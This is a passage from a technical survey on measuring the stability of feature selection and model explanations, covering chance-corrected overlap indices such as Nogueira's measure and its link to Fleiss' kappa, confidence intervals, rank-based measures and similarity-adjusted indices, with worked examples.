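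The other six measures are based on how often each candidate, or each whole set, appears. Goh's measure is the average selection frequency, which equals the average set size divided by $d$ and so contains no information about stability. Křížek's measure is the entropy of the whole sets, which doesn't account for partial overlap. If two runs select $\{A, B\}$ and two select $\{C, D\}$, the value is the same as if two select $\{A, C\}$ and two select $\{C, D\}$, although all four runs select $C$ in the second case. Relative weighted consistency gives a perfect score when two runs select $\{A, B\}$ and two select $\{A, B, C\}$.

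Software packages still offer many of these indices side by side. The RDocumentation page for *stabm*, an R package of stability measures, lists which ones are corrected for chance, and Dice and Hamming are among those that aren't.

Pearson's correlation came close to solving the problem earlier. Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, wrote each set as a row of ones and zeros and found that the correlation between rows had all the properties they required at the time. Bommert and colleagues also preferred the correlation after comparing measures on gene data. For sets of equal size, it is the same as Kuncheva's index.

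### Nogueira's measure

The measure that Nogueira and colleagues proposed in 2018 uses the columns of the selection matrix rather than pairs of rows. A perfectly stable procedure has zero variance in every column. If a procedure selects at random, the expected variance of each candidate is about $\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)$, where $\bar k$ is the average set size. This is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability $\bar k/d$. Dividing the observed average variance by the random one gives a measure of instability, and subtracting it from 1 gives the score:

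$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f).$$

When every run selects $k$ candidates, $\hat\Phi$ is exactly the mean of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. The proof takes one step. The mean number shared is $k-\sum s_f^2$, and putting this in place of $r$ in Kuncheva's formula gives

$$\frac{k - \sum s_f^2 - k^2/d}{k-k^2/d} = 1 - \frac{\sum s_f^2}{k(1-k/d)}.$$

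An example with unequal sets is easy to work by hand. Four runs select {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3}. The six pairwise Jaccard indices are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.65. For Nogueira's measure:

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance $s_f^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

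The variances add up to 0.75, and the average set size is 3.25. If there are ten candidates, the score is

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{0.75}{3.25 \times (1-0.325)} = 0.66.$$

If there are 1,000 candidates, the same four sets score 0.77. The Jaccard index stays at 0.65.

Nogueira's measure is also quick to compute for large matrices because it needs only one pass over the matrix, whereas comparing every pair of Méloux and colleagues' 330 circuits would take 54,285 comparisons. Candidates that no run selects have zero variance, so only the 464 edges that appear in some circuit contribute to the sum.

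The random variance above is exact only when the sets have equal sizes. Nogueira and colleagues illustrate their proof with three candidates and two runs, one selecting a single candidate and the other selecting two. Their formula gives an expected variance of 1/4, but enumerating the nine equally likely matrices gives 5/18, so random selection scores −0.11 on average instead of 0. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of runs. For the four sets above, with $d=10$, it is about 0.003, which is negligible.

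The second correction concerns monotonicity, which requires the score to fall as the total variance rises. *Stability Properties of Feature Selection Measures* (2024) proves that Nogueira's measure can violate this property, although a different version of it holds. Violations arise when the average set size changes. With ten candidates, two runs that select {1} and {2} have a total variance of 1 and a score of −0.11. Two runs that select {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} have a total variance of 2 and a score of 0.20. The second pair's higher score seems right, since its sets share three candidates and the first pair's share none. The fault is in the wording of the property, which should hold the average set size fixed.

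### The link to Fleiss' kappa

Medical statisticians had already solved a similar problem. Suppose that several doctors each say whether each of a group of patients has some condition. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, measures how far the doctors agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Nogueira and colleagues treat each run as a doctor and each candidate as a patient, with "selected" and "not selected" as the two diagnoses. The observed agreement is then $1-\frac{2}{d}\sum s_f^2$, and the expected agreement is $1-2\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)$. Substituting these into the formula for kappa gives exactly $\hat\Phi$.

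In the worked example with ten candidates, two runs agree about a candidate 85% of the time on average, and agreement by chance would be about 56%. Kappa is therefore $(0.85-0.56)/(1-0.56)$, which is again 0.66.

The observed agreement here is the mean Hamming similarity, and correcting it for chance fixes the flaw that makes it unsuitable for sparse explanations. The two disjoint 400-edge circuits that scored 0.975 on Hamming similarity score −0.01 after the correction.

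### Confidence intervals and tests

Any stability score is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Because of the link to kappa, Nogueira and colleagues could adapt an existing formula for its variance. Write $q=\bar k/d$ for the average share selected, $q_i = k_i/d$ for the share that run $i$ selected, and $z_{i,f}$ for the entry in row $i$ and column $f$ of the selection matrix. Each run gets a value

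$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{q(1-q)}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f} z_{i,f}\,\hat p_f - q_i q + \frac{\hat\Phi}{2}\left(2qq_i - q_i - q + 1\right)\right],$$

which is high when the run selects candidates that other runs often select too. The variance of the score and its 95% confidence interval are

$$v = \frac{4}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2, \qquad \hat\Phi \pm 1.96\sqrt{v},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the mean of the $\phi_i$. For the worked example with $d=10$ the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.84, so four runs say little about the true stability.

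The formula correctly treats each run as the unit of evidence. When there are many candidates, it gives a standard error of 0.15 for the previous section's ten runs, where nine were identical and one had no overlap with the rest. The jackknife gives 0.2. In simulations with 100 runs, Nogueira and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

The intervals are less trustworthy with few runs. In the nine-and-one example, the upper limit is 1.10, which is an impossible value. If all the runs are identical, the interval has zero width, even with only two runs. The interval also covers only the kind of variation that the runs contain. If they are all resamples of one dataset, it does not measure how much the explanation would change with an independent dataset. In Ein-Dor and colleagues' cancer study, that change was far larger than the change between resamples.

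To test whether two methods, A and B, are equally stable, one divides the difference between their scores by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{\hat\Phi_B - \hat\Phi_A}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}.$$

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Nogueira and colleagues used this test to compare an ordinary regression-based selection method with stability selection on four datasets, with 100 resamples of each. Stability selection scored higher at every setting they tried, but some of the differences on two of the datasets were not significant.

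Adding the two variances assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. Researchers often apply both methods to the same resamples, but then the scores tend to rise and fall together, and the test overestimates the uncertainty. To avoid this, researchers can leave out one resample at a time from both methods and record how the difference between their scores changes.

A similar test checks whether the true stability exceeds a chosen value $\Phi_0$. It divides $\hat\Phi-\Phi_0$ by $\sqrt{v}$ and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the result is at least 1.64. For choosing $\Phi_0$, Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale that Fleiss and co-authors proposed for kappa. On this scale, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.75 is intermediate to good, and above 0.75 is excellent.

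*Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), a microbiome study by other researchers, adopted the measure as the only one with all five properties. But a measure with all five can still give misleading results, for several reasons.

### Which candidates count

The score depends on $d$, and analysts can often choose $d$. In the worked example, one analyst might count only the five candidates that some run selected. Another might count ten, and a third might include 990 more that no run would ever select:

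| $d$ | Nogueira's measure | Fleiss' label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | Poor |
| 10 | 0.66 | Intermediate to good |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | Excellent |

The four sets are the same in every row. Anyone who wants a better score can pad the pool with irrelevant candidates.

Something like this happens by accident in gene studies, because microarrays include many genes that barely register in any sample and so rarely reach the top of a ranking. When Fury and colleagues removed the 7,000 genes with the weakest signal, 15,283 remained, and the expected overlap between top-5,000 lists rose from about 1,122 genes to 1,636. The largest excess over the expected overlap fell from between 600 and 800 genes to between 400 and 600. The main finding, that the lists overlapped much more than chance would predict, still held, but the agreement was weaker than it had first appeared.

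How much this matters depends on the share of candidates that each run selects. Adding candidates that no run selects reduces the instability, $1-\hat\Phi$, by at most a proportion $\bar k/d$, calculated with the original $d$. If a circuit contains 2% of a model's edges and scores 0.75, adding such edges could therefore raise its score to at most 0.755. For a top-five list from a ten-token sentence, adding such tokens could reduce the instability by up to half.

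For short texts, the analyst should choose the rule for counting candidates before looking at the results. The natural rule is to count everything the procedure could have selected. Commas belong in $d$ if the method can assign them a high score, but not if the software removes them first. The rule that produced $d=5$ above is wrong because nobody could have known before the runs which five candidates would appear. If two rules are both reasonable, reporting the score under each takes little extra work.

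### What counts as random

Even with the right $d$, the null model assumes that a random procedure is equally likely to select any candidate, which is often unrealistic. Suppose that a 20-token sentence has eight content words, such as nouns and verbs, and that a procedure picks five of these at random. Two runs share $25/8 \approx 3.1$ tokens on average. With $d=20$, the average score is 0.5, which is "intermediate to good" on Fleiss' scale, even though the procedure doesn't use the model it is supposed to explain.

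The score under the uniform null is defensible if the question is whether the procedure has any consistent preferences. The procedure consistently prefers content words. Nogueira and colleagues intend the correction to leave only the agreement due to "the systematic decision-making of the feature selection algorithm", and consistently avoiding the word "the" fits that description. But someone who reads an explanation usually wants to know whether the choice among plausible words is stable, and this score doesn't measure that.

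Kuncheva's general form works with any expected overlap, so the null model can be replaced. One option is to divide the candidates into groups and assume random selection only within each group. If both runs select $k_g$ of the $d_g$ candidates in group $g$, the expected overlap is $\sum_g k_g^2/d_g$. Suppose two runs each select four of the eight content words and one of the 12 other tokens, and they share three tokens in total. The expected overlap is $16/8 + 1/12 = 2.08$, so the index is $(3-2.08)/(5-2.08) = 0.31$, compared with 0.47 under the uniform null.

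A second option is to measure the expected overlap instead of deriving it. The analyst could run the same explanation method on a network with random weights and use the overlap between those explanations as the chance level. This control would capture overlap caused by the method or the input alone, including from sources the analyst hadn't thought of. It would need many runs, and a network with random weights may be an odd comparison for a trained one, but the assumption would at least be explicit.

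The null model must not be estimated from the runs being scored. If an analyst sets each candidate's selection probability to its selection frequency in those runs, the expected overlap will nearly equal the observed overlap, and every procedure will score about 0.

This problem also arises when statisticians measure agreement between raters. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare several alternatives to kappa. Two of these, Aickin's alpha and Andrés and Marzo's delta, allow for the possibility that raters are more likely to classify some cases by chance than others. Both are designed for two raters, so they would need to be extended to handle a matrix with hundreds of runs.

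### One set inside another

Correcting for chance does not remove the penalty for unequal sizes. The previous section's example, a 100-edge circuit contained in a 200-edge one, had a Jaccard index of 0.5, and in GPT-2 small it scores 0.67 on Nogueira's measure. The two runs may agree completely about which edges matter and differ only in where they cut off the list, but a reader could still mistake the score for a sign that they disagree.

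Nogueira and colleagues want this result, since their fourth property allows the top score only for identical sets. Wald's measure, the alternative, gives the same score to a nearly identical pair of nested sets as to a single token inside a list of 19. Their choice seems better for a general-purpose index. An analyst who cares only about the order in which candidates enter the list can cut all the runs off at the same $k$, or also report containment.

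### Kappa's prevalence problem

Nogueira's measure is a form of kappa, so criticisms of kappa also apply to it. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out that two raters can agree on almost every case and still have a low kappa if one diagnosis is much more common than the other. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that this paradox affects all kappa-like measures. Gwet attributed it to the way kappa estimates chance agreement, and proposed a replacement called AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008).

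Shankar and Bangdiwala work through the paradox with 100 cases and two raters. The table below treats their raters as runs and their cases as candidates, with "not selected" as the more common category. Swapping the two categories would not change kappa, AC1 or the B-statistic, which is the alternative they recommend.

| Both select | Only one selects | Neither selects | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | B | Jaccard |
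|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 15 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0 |

This kappa is Cohen's version for two raters. Nogueira's measure gives almost the same values, with 0.31 in the second row.

The low kappa scores in the second and third rows are troubling for doctors, who agree on at least 85 of 100 patients, because agreeing that a patient is healthy is meaningful. For explanations, the low scores are appropriate. In the third row, each run selects five candidates and the two runs have none in common. Both leave out the other 90, but this isn't evidence of stability, because almost any two short lists would leave them out. AC1 and B solve the medical problem by giving credit for those 90, so they would score two completely different explanations as nearly identical. Replacing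 kappa with either one will make a stability study less reliable.

Prevalence still makes it hard to compare scores between settings. Imagine a procedure that, in each run, independently selects each important candidate with probability 0.95 and each unimportant one with probability 0.05. Its reliability for any single candidate never changes, but its expected score does:

| Share of candidates that are important | Nogueira's measure |
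|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.14 |

The low score in the last row reflects real instability in the list. When only 1% of candidates are important, about five in six of the selected candidates are false picks, and these change from run to run. But the difference between 0.81 and 0.14 comes from the task, not the procedure, so a lower score on circuits than on tokens doesn't show that the method works worse on circuits.

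*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) warns more generally against relying on one summary figure for every question about agreement. Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. When the positive decision is "selected", positive agreement is the Dice index. Applied to stability studies, their advice would therefore amount to reporting plain overlap alongside the corrected score. This is good advice because the two together show how much of the overlap the null model accounts for.

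### Where the benchmarks come from

Fleiss' scale is poorly justified here. It comes from work on agreement between raters, and Nogueira and colleagues adopt it without testing whether a set of candidates becomes more useful at 0.40 or 0.75. Kuncheva's threshold of 0.5 does come from an experiment on feature selection, but that experiment was exploratory and concerned which subset to keep. Bommert and colleagues argue that stability values are useful only for comparisons on the same dataset. The score also depends on what the analyst varies between runs, as the gap between resampled and paraphrased circuits showed, and no fixed threshold can account for that.

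The same experiment gives a more useful benchmark. In the example with eight content words, a procedure that picks among them at random scores 0.5 on average, so an attribution method that scores 0.55 on the same sentence is only slightly better than random selection, whatever Fleiss' label for it. The analyst can set $\Phi_0 = 0.5$ in the one-sided test to check whether the method scores significantly higher.

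## Comparing rankings and scores instead of sets

Some researchers object to cutting the list off at $k$ at all, since the cut discards the order and the scores and makes the result sensitive to near-ties. Suppose that a method scores five tokens in two runs and the analyst keeps the top two:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | A, B |
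| Run 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.02 | A, C |

No score moved by more than 0.01, but feature agreement is only 0.5, the Jaccard index 0.33 and Kuncheva's index 0.17. If we compared the top three tokens instead of the top two, all three indices would be 1. Each run's top-two set would also be unchanged if C had jumped from 0.01 to 0.31 between the runs, which would be a far more serious change.

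One repair is to count a candidate below the cut as a partial member of the set, in proportion to its score, as the fuzzy Jaccard index of Petković and colleagues does. C's membership in run 1 is its score divided by the lowest selected score, 0.30/0.31 = 0.97, and B's in run 2 is the same. The index sums the smaller of each candidate's two memberships and divides by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 0.98 here. However, a method that gives every candidate almost the same score will get nearly 1 even if its order is random. The index is also hard to correct for chance, because its expected value depends on how the scores are distributed.

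### What each measure weights

The more common alternative is to compare the whole rankings. Spearman's correlation uses the difference between a candidate's ranks $r_i$ and $r_i'$ in the two runs:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r_i')^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation, the usual measure of a straight-line relationship, applied to ranks instead of scores (*Ties Matter*, 2023). It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. It gives every place in the ranking equal weight.

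Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for comparing search engines, whose result lists are long and contain different documents. For two complete rankings of the same $d$ candidates it is

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{h=1}^{d} p^{\,h-1} A_h + p^{d},$$

where $A_h$ is the share of the top $h$ places that the two lists have in common. The analyst chooses $p$, between 0 and 1. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places, and a large one spreads it down the list.

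The index in *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* turns each ranking into a set of weights that add up to 1. The candidate at rank $r$ gets

$$\frac{1}{2d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d}\right),$$

which for five candidates gives 0.33, 0.23, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12. The index then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$, a measure of how far the runs' weights lie from their average, and compares it with the value $D^*$ for random rankings:

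$$S_{JS} = 1 - \frac{D}{D^*}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{\bar w_i}.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is candidate $i$'s weight in run $j$, and $\bar w_i$ is its average over the runs. The same formula works for ranked top-$k$ lists, where candidates outside the top $k$ get zero weight, and for plain sets, where each member gets a weight of $1/k$.

Suppose that one run ranks five candidates A to E and a second run makes one change to that order. The measures respond as follows, with $p = 0.8$:

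| Second run | Feature agreement, $k=2$ | Spearman | RBO | $S_{JS}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps places 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Swaps places 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Swaps places 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Swaps places 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order | 0 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Is random (average) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Measures of magnitude ignore ranks. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the candidates' scores. For the two runs at the start of this section, it is 0.014, and Pearson's correlation between the scores is 0.999.

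### Chance levels and the choice of weight

The last two rows of the table show that rank-biased overlap needs its own correction for chance. At depth $h$, two random rankings share $h/d$ of their candidates on average, which makes the expected score

$$\frac{1-p^d}{d(1-p)}.$$

With ten candidates and $p = 0.9$, random rankings score 0.65 on average. Kuncheva's general form can remove this baseline, but it doesn't determine which $p$ to use. Suppose one method's runs swap the first two of five candidates, while another's keep the first and reverse the other four. At $p = 0.5$, the first method scores 0.50 and the second 0.78. At $p = 0.9$, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.88, so the choice of $p$ changes which method scores as more stable.

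The Jensen–Shannon index has a built-in correction, but it works only with many runs. $D^*$ assumes that random runs average out to equal weights, and two runs can't do that, which is why random pairs score 0.52 in the table. The problem is worse for sparse sets, because $D$ can't exceed $\log M$, whereas $D^*$ is $\log(d/k)$. Ten runs that each select 64 of 16,384 SAE features would therefore score 0.58 even with no feature in common. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell tested the index on 100 simulated runs that each kept 600 of 2,000 features, and under those conditions it stayed close to Kuncheva's index. With the overlap fixed at about 350 features, it also gave a lower score when the runs disagreed about the top of the list, a difference Kuncheva's index can't detect. The effect of order is modest, though, since runs that selected the same 600 features in completely random order still scored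 just over 0.90.

### Long tails and exact ties

Spearman's equal weighting is a serious weakness for attributions, where a few candidates usually score high and the rest score close to zero. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with two explanations for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One gives *great* a score of 1.00 and the other words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. The other gives *great* 0.80 and the remaining words scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01. Both explanations attribute the prediction mainly to *great*, yet their Spearman correlation is −0.25. Their Kendall correlation, which compares the number of word pairs ranked in the same order with the number ranked in opposite order, is −0.43.

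Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation instead, which is 0.99 here. This gives the right answer for their sentence, but only because one word dominates. Pearson's correlation would stay near 1 however the scores of the other six words changed, so it would be almost useless to someone who also wanted to know the second and third most important words. Jukić and colleagues also found that Pearson's values were consistently higher than Kendall's on real classifiers, but this is weak evidence for preferring Pearson's because the two are on different scales. For example, scores that follow a bivariate normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.94 have a Kendall correlation of only 0.78.

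Exact ties can have the opposite effect and inflate a rank measure. LIME often keeps only a few candidate features and gives all the others a coefficient of zero. If the software breaks these ties by column order, the features with zero coefficients are ranked in nearly the same order in both runs, which counts as agreement. If two runs each give nonzero scores to ten of 278 features, with no overlap between the two sets of ten, and the selected features are spread evenly across the columns, Spearman's correlation is then about 0.86.

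Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same kind of inflation in search-engine rankings, where on average 26% of documents were tied. Breaking ties at random avoids the bias but adds noise. They offer versions of rank-biased overlap that handle ties directly. One averages over every possible order of the tied items and suits comparisons with a reference ranking. Another also corrects for the information lost to ties and is the natural choice for comparing two runs of one method, since neither is the reference.

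### When a distance looks small and the top features change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. SHAP removes a feature from an input by filling in values from a background sample of other data, so a new sample can change the explanation. They used four tabular datasets on income, credit and diabetes, with 8 to 16 features each, and five types of model. For every test case, they ran SHAP five times with different samples of 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs of runs. In separate runs, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and rerunning SHAP caused more on the two large ones.

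They measured the Euclidean distance between scores, the Jaccard distance between top-three sets (1 minus the Jaccard index) and rank-biased overlap. Each measure had a random baseline. For distances, they divided a total score of 0.4 at random among the features, giving more to a leading group, and computed the typical distance between two such explanations. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which starts from a shared ranking and makes a new one less likely the more pairs of features it reverses. They varied the settings of both baselines and took the lowest result as the threshold.

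Almost no pair of runs exceeded the distance threshold. For one neural network, however, the top-three sets exceeded their own threshold in 24% to 49% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The network rated one applicant a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94, but no feature made that applicant's top three in at least four of the five runs. The applicant's credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, although its score varied only between 0.018 and 0.088. This case was extreme, since the median applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

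The contrast between 0% and 49% partly reflects the baselines. By Hwang and colleagues' formula, the distance threshold for the dataset with the 49% figure is about 0.12, roughly the distance between two unrelated explanations. If each explanation's absolute scores add up to 0.05, two explanations can't be more than 0.10 apart, even if they have nothing in common. The top-three threshold, by contrast, was so low that any change in the set exceeded it. Hwang and colleagues also have stronger evidence, which doesn't depend on a baseline, that the rank changes went well beyond swaps at the top-three cutoff. In the same dataset, the most important feature differed in 43% of pairs, compared with 4% and 6% in the two small datasets.

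In that dataset, increasing the background data from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs of runs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. Summarising the background by clustering also made the runs more consistent, but their top three features often differed from those found using the full background. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples.

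### Measuring the gaps between candidates

Whether a change in scores alters a ranking depends on the gap between neighbouring candidates. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure that gap in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They run an explainer 50 times on each input and estimate the distribution of every feature's score. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of their distributions' shared area to their combined area, a continuous version of the Jaccard distance. An explanation is *k-stable* if its top $k$ features all lie at least 0.9 apart, and its stability score is the largest such $k$. For two normal distributions of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means that their averages are 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the scores vary independently, a single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

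For calibration they included an explainer that produces random scores, and compared it with SHAP, LIME and DiCE (a method that looks for small changes to the input that would alter the prediction) on 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. All three methods did at least as well as the random explainer in every case. Conti and colleagues regard this as validating the baseline, but "at least as well" includes draws. Their figures for a random forest also show how often each method did strictly better:

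| | Churn | Diabetes | Heart | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 100% | 84% | 98% |
| LIME | 82% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| DiCE | 4% | 66% | 36% | 18% |

On the churn data, DiCE's ranking was almost never more reliable than a random one. SHAP's results were perfect because it used so many samples that its scores were nearly identical in every run on the churn and diabetes data. When scores vary this little, even a tiny gap between two features counts as complete separation, although a slight change in the data might still reverse their order.

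The same idea can help choose $k$. The analyst can check whether every feature in the top $k$ is clearly separated from every feature outside it, regardless of the order within the top $k$. For LIME on the churn data, this held in about 30% of cases for $k=4$ and about 60% for $k=6$, so six is the better cutoff of the two by this test.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, had already measured the stability of variable selection and of coefficients separately, so that a low value shows which of the two is changing. Their Variables Stability Index is the average feature agreement between LIME runs. For the Coefficients Stability Index, they put a 95% confidence interval around each variable's coefficient in each run, calculate the share of interval pairs that overlap for each variable, and average over the variables.

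The division is useful, but overlap between intervals is a lenient test. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, those from two independent runs will overlap more than 99% of the time, however noisy the coefficients are. The coefficient index can therefore be high when the coefficients vary a lot or even change sign. The standard deviation of each coefficient across runs would be more informative.

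### Matching the measure to the reader

Most readers, like the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' interviews, look only at the top few candidates. If an interface highlights five words without ordering them, a chance-corrected set index at $k=5$ is appropriate, because a rank index would count changes that the reader never sees.

If the interface numbers the words, order matters too. A top-weighted index suits this case if the analyst fixes $p$ in advance and reports the chance level. The share of run pairs with the same top-ranked candidate is easier to understand and needs no $p$. Spearman's correlation is appropriate only when someone will use the whole ranking, such as a laboratory that plans to work down a list of genes. Cueto-López, García-Ordás and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection for a Risk Prediction Model*, computed Spearman's correlation for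 full rankings of 100 possible risk factors for colorectal cancer and used the Jaccard index for the top of the list.

Distances between scores are useful when the scores have a meaning of their own, as SHAP values do, and they help explain low stability in sets or rankings. If the top five features keep changing while the scores barely move, the candidates are nearly tied, and the explanation should present them as tied instead of choosing five. If the scores also move a lot, either the method needs more samples or the models really differ, and changing $k$ will not fix the instability.

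## Treating interchangeable features as the same

The overlap indices described so far match features by name. Suppose two genes rise and fall together in nearly every patient. They carry almost the same information about the disease, so a selection algorithm may pick one in the first run and the other in the second. An index that compares names counts this as complete disagreement. In *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020) argue that it should count as agreement, since the algorithm found the same information both times.

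Such swaps can greatly lower the stability score. Suppose genes A and A′ are near-copies, as are B and B′, and four runs select {A, B}, {A′, B}, {A, B′} and {A′, B′}. Every run selects one gene from each pair, but the mean of Kuncheva's index is only about 1/3 if there are thousands of genes.

Neighbouring words can share evidence in a similar way. In "extremely poor", the two words together express one negative judgement, and an attribution may give most of the credit to either.

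Bommert and Rahnenführer distinguish such swaps from two other causes of instability. One is too few observations, and an index should penalise the instability this causes. The other is that different feature sets can be equivalent as wholes without their members matching one to one. Ein-Dor and colleagues' alternative sets of 70 genes may be an example. No existing index accounts for this kind of equivalence.

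### How similarity enters the overlap

The analyst starts with a similarity matrix, which gives each pair of candidate features a value between 0 and 1, such as the absolute correlation between two genes. Two features count as interchangeable if their similarity is at or above a threshold $\theta$. Bommert and Rahnenführer set $\theta$ to 0.9.

Suppose that two runs select sets of sizes $a$ and $b$ and share $r$ candidates. Let $A_{12}$ be the number of candidates selected only by run 1 that have a stand-in among those selected only by run 2, and let $A_{21}$ be the same count in the other direction. The index that Bommert and Rahnenführer recommend, SMA-Count, is

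$$\frac{r + \min(A_{12}, A_{21}) - E}{\sqrt{ab} - E},$$

where $E$ is the average of $r + \min(A_{12}, A_{21})$ for random sets of the same sizes. No general formula gives $E$, because it depends on the similarity matrix. Bommert and Rahnenführer therefore draw 10,000 random pairs of sets and take the average. If no candidates are similar and the sets have equal sizes, the result is Kuncheva's index.

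This index is meant to avoid the defects of two earlier ones. The first, by Zucknick and co-authors, adds correlations to the numerator of the Jaccard index but doesn't correct for chance. It also gives very little credit for swapping similar features in large sets. If two runs select five genes each, and each gene's only close match is a gene in the other set with a correlation of 0.95, the score is just 0.19.

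The second, which builds on scores by Zhang and Yu and their co-authors, does correct for chance but uses the average of $A_{12}$ and $A_{21}$ instead of the minimum. If one run selects a single gene and the other selects two near-copies of it, this index gives a perfect score even though one set is twice as large. SMA-Count gives the same two sets 0.49 in a pool of seven features with one group of three near-copies and two groups of two.

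Bommert and Rahnenführer also tried three other ways of counting swaps, the strictest of which finds the largest one-to-one matching between the two sets. All the variants gave nearly the same results, and they chose SMA-Count because it was faster. But SMA-Count can credit too many swaps. Suppose one run selects two copies of gene A and one of gene B, while the other selects a third copy of A and two different copies of B. Only two one-to-one swaps are possible, but SMA-Count credits three and gives a perfect score. Bommert and Rahnenführer compared the variants on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of the seven features above, but this test could not reveal the problem because it occurs only with at least two groups of three interchangeable features. The evidence that the problem rarely matters comes from their four real datasets. Matching takes little compute for a top-five list of tokens, so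 there is little reason to use SMA-Count there.

Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, took a different route and generalized Nogueira's measure:

$$\Phi_S = 1 - \frac{\text{tr}(SK)}{\text{tr}(S\Sigma_0)}.$$

Here $S$ is the similarity matrix, $K$ holds the variances and covariances of the columns of the selection matrix, and $\Sigma_0$ holds their expected values under random selection. In the four-run example, A and A′ each have a variance of 1/3. They never appear together, so their covariance is −1/3. If their similarity is 1, the variances and covariances cancel. The same happens for B and B′, so the score is 1. This version needs no threshold, because $S$ can contain the correlations themselves.

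Some evidence suggests that adjusting for similarity is useful in practice. In *Employing an Adjusted Stability Measure for Multi-Criteria Model Fitting*, Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2021) simulated data with blocks of features that correlated at 0.95, and chose the size of a regression model by both its accuracy and its stability. With 200 features, SMA-Count led to far fewer irrelevant or redundant features than the unadjusted index did, with similar accuracy and slightly more missed features. With 2,000 or more features, the benefit appeared only when the blocks were large. However, the scoring counted any feature from the right block as correct, which assumes that features in a block are interchangeable.

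### A worked example with no shared tokens

Take this invented review, which has 20 words: "Surprisingly low stakes, extremely poor acting, absolutely terrible ending, but the plot is not bad and the music really works." Two runs return these top-five lists:

| Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|
| surprisingly | low |
| extremely | poor |
| absolutely | terrible |
| not | bad |
| acting | ending |

The lists share no words, so the Jaccard index is 0 and Kuncheva's index is −0.33. If the analyst treats the two words in each of the first four rows as interchangeable, then $r = 0$ and $A_{12} = A_{21} = 4$.

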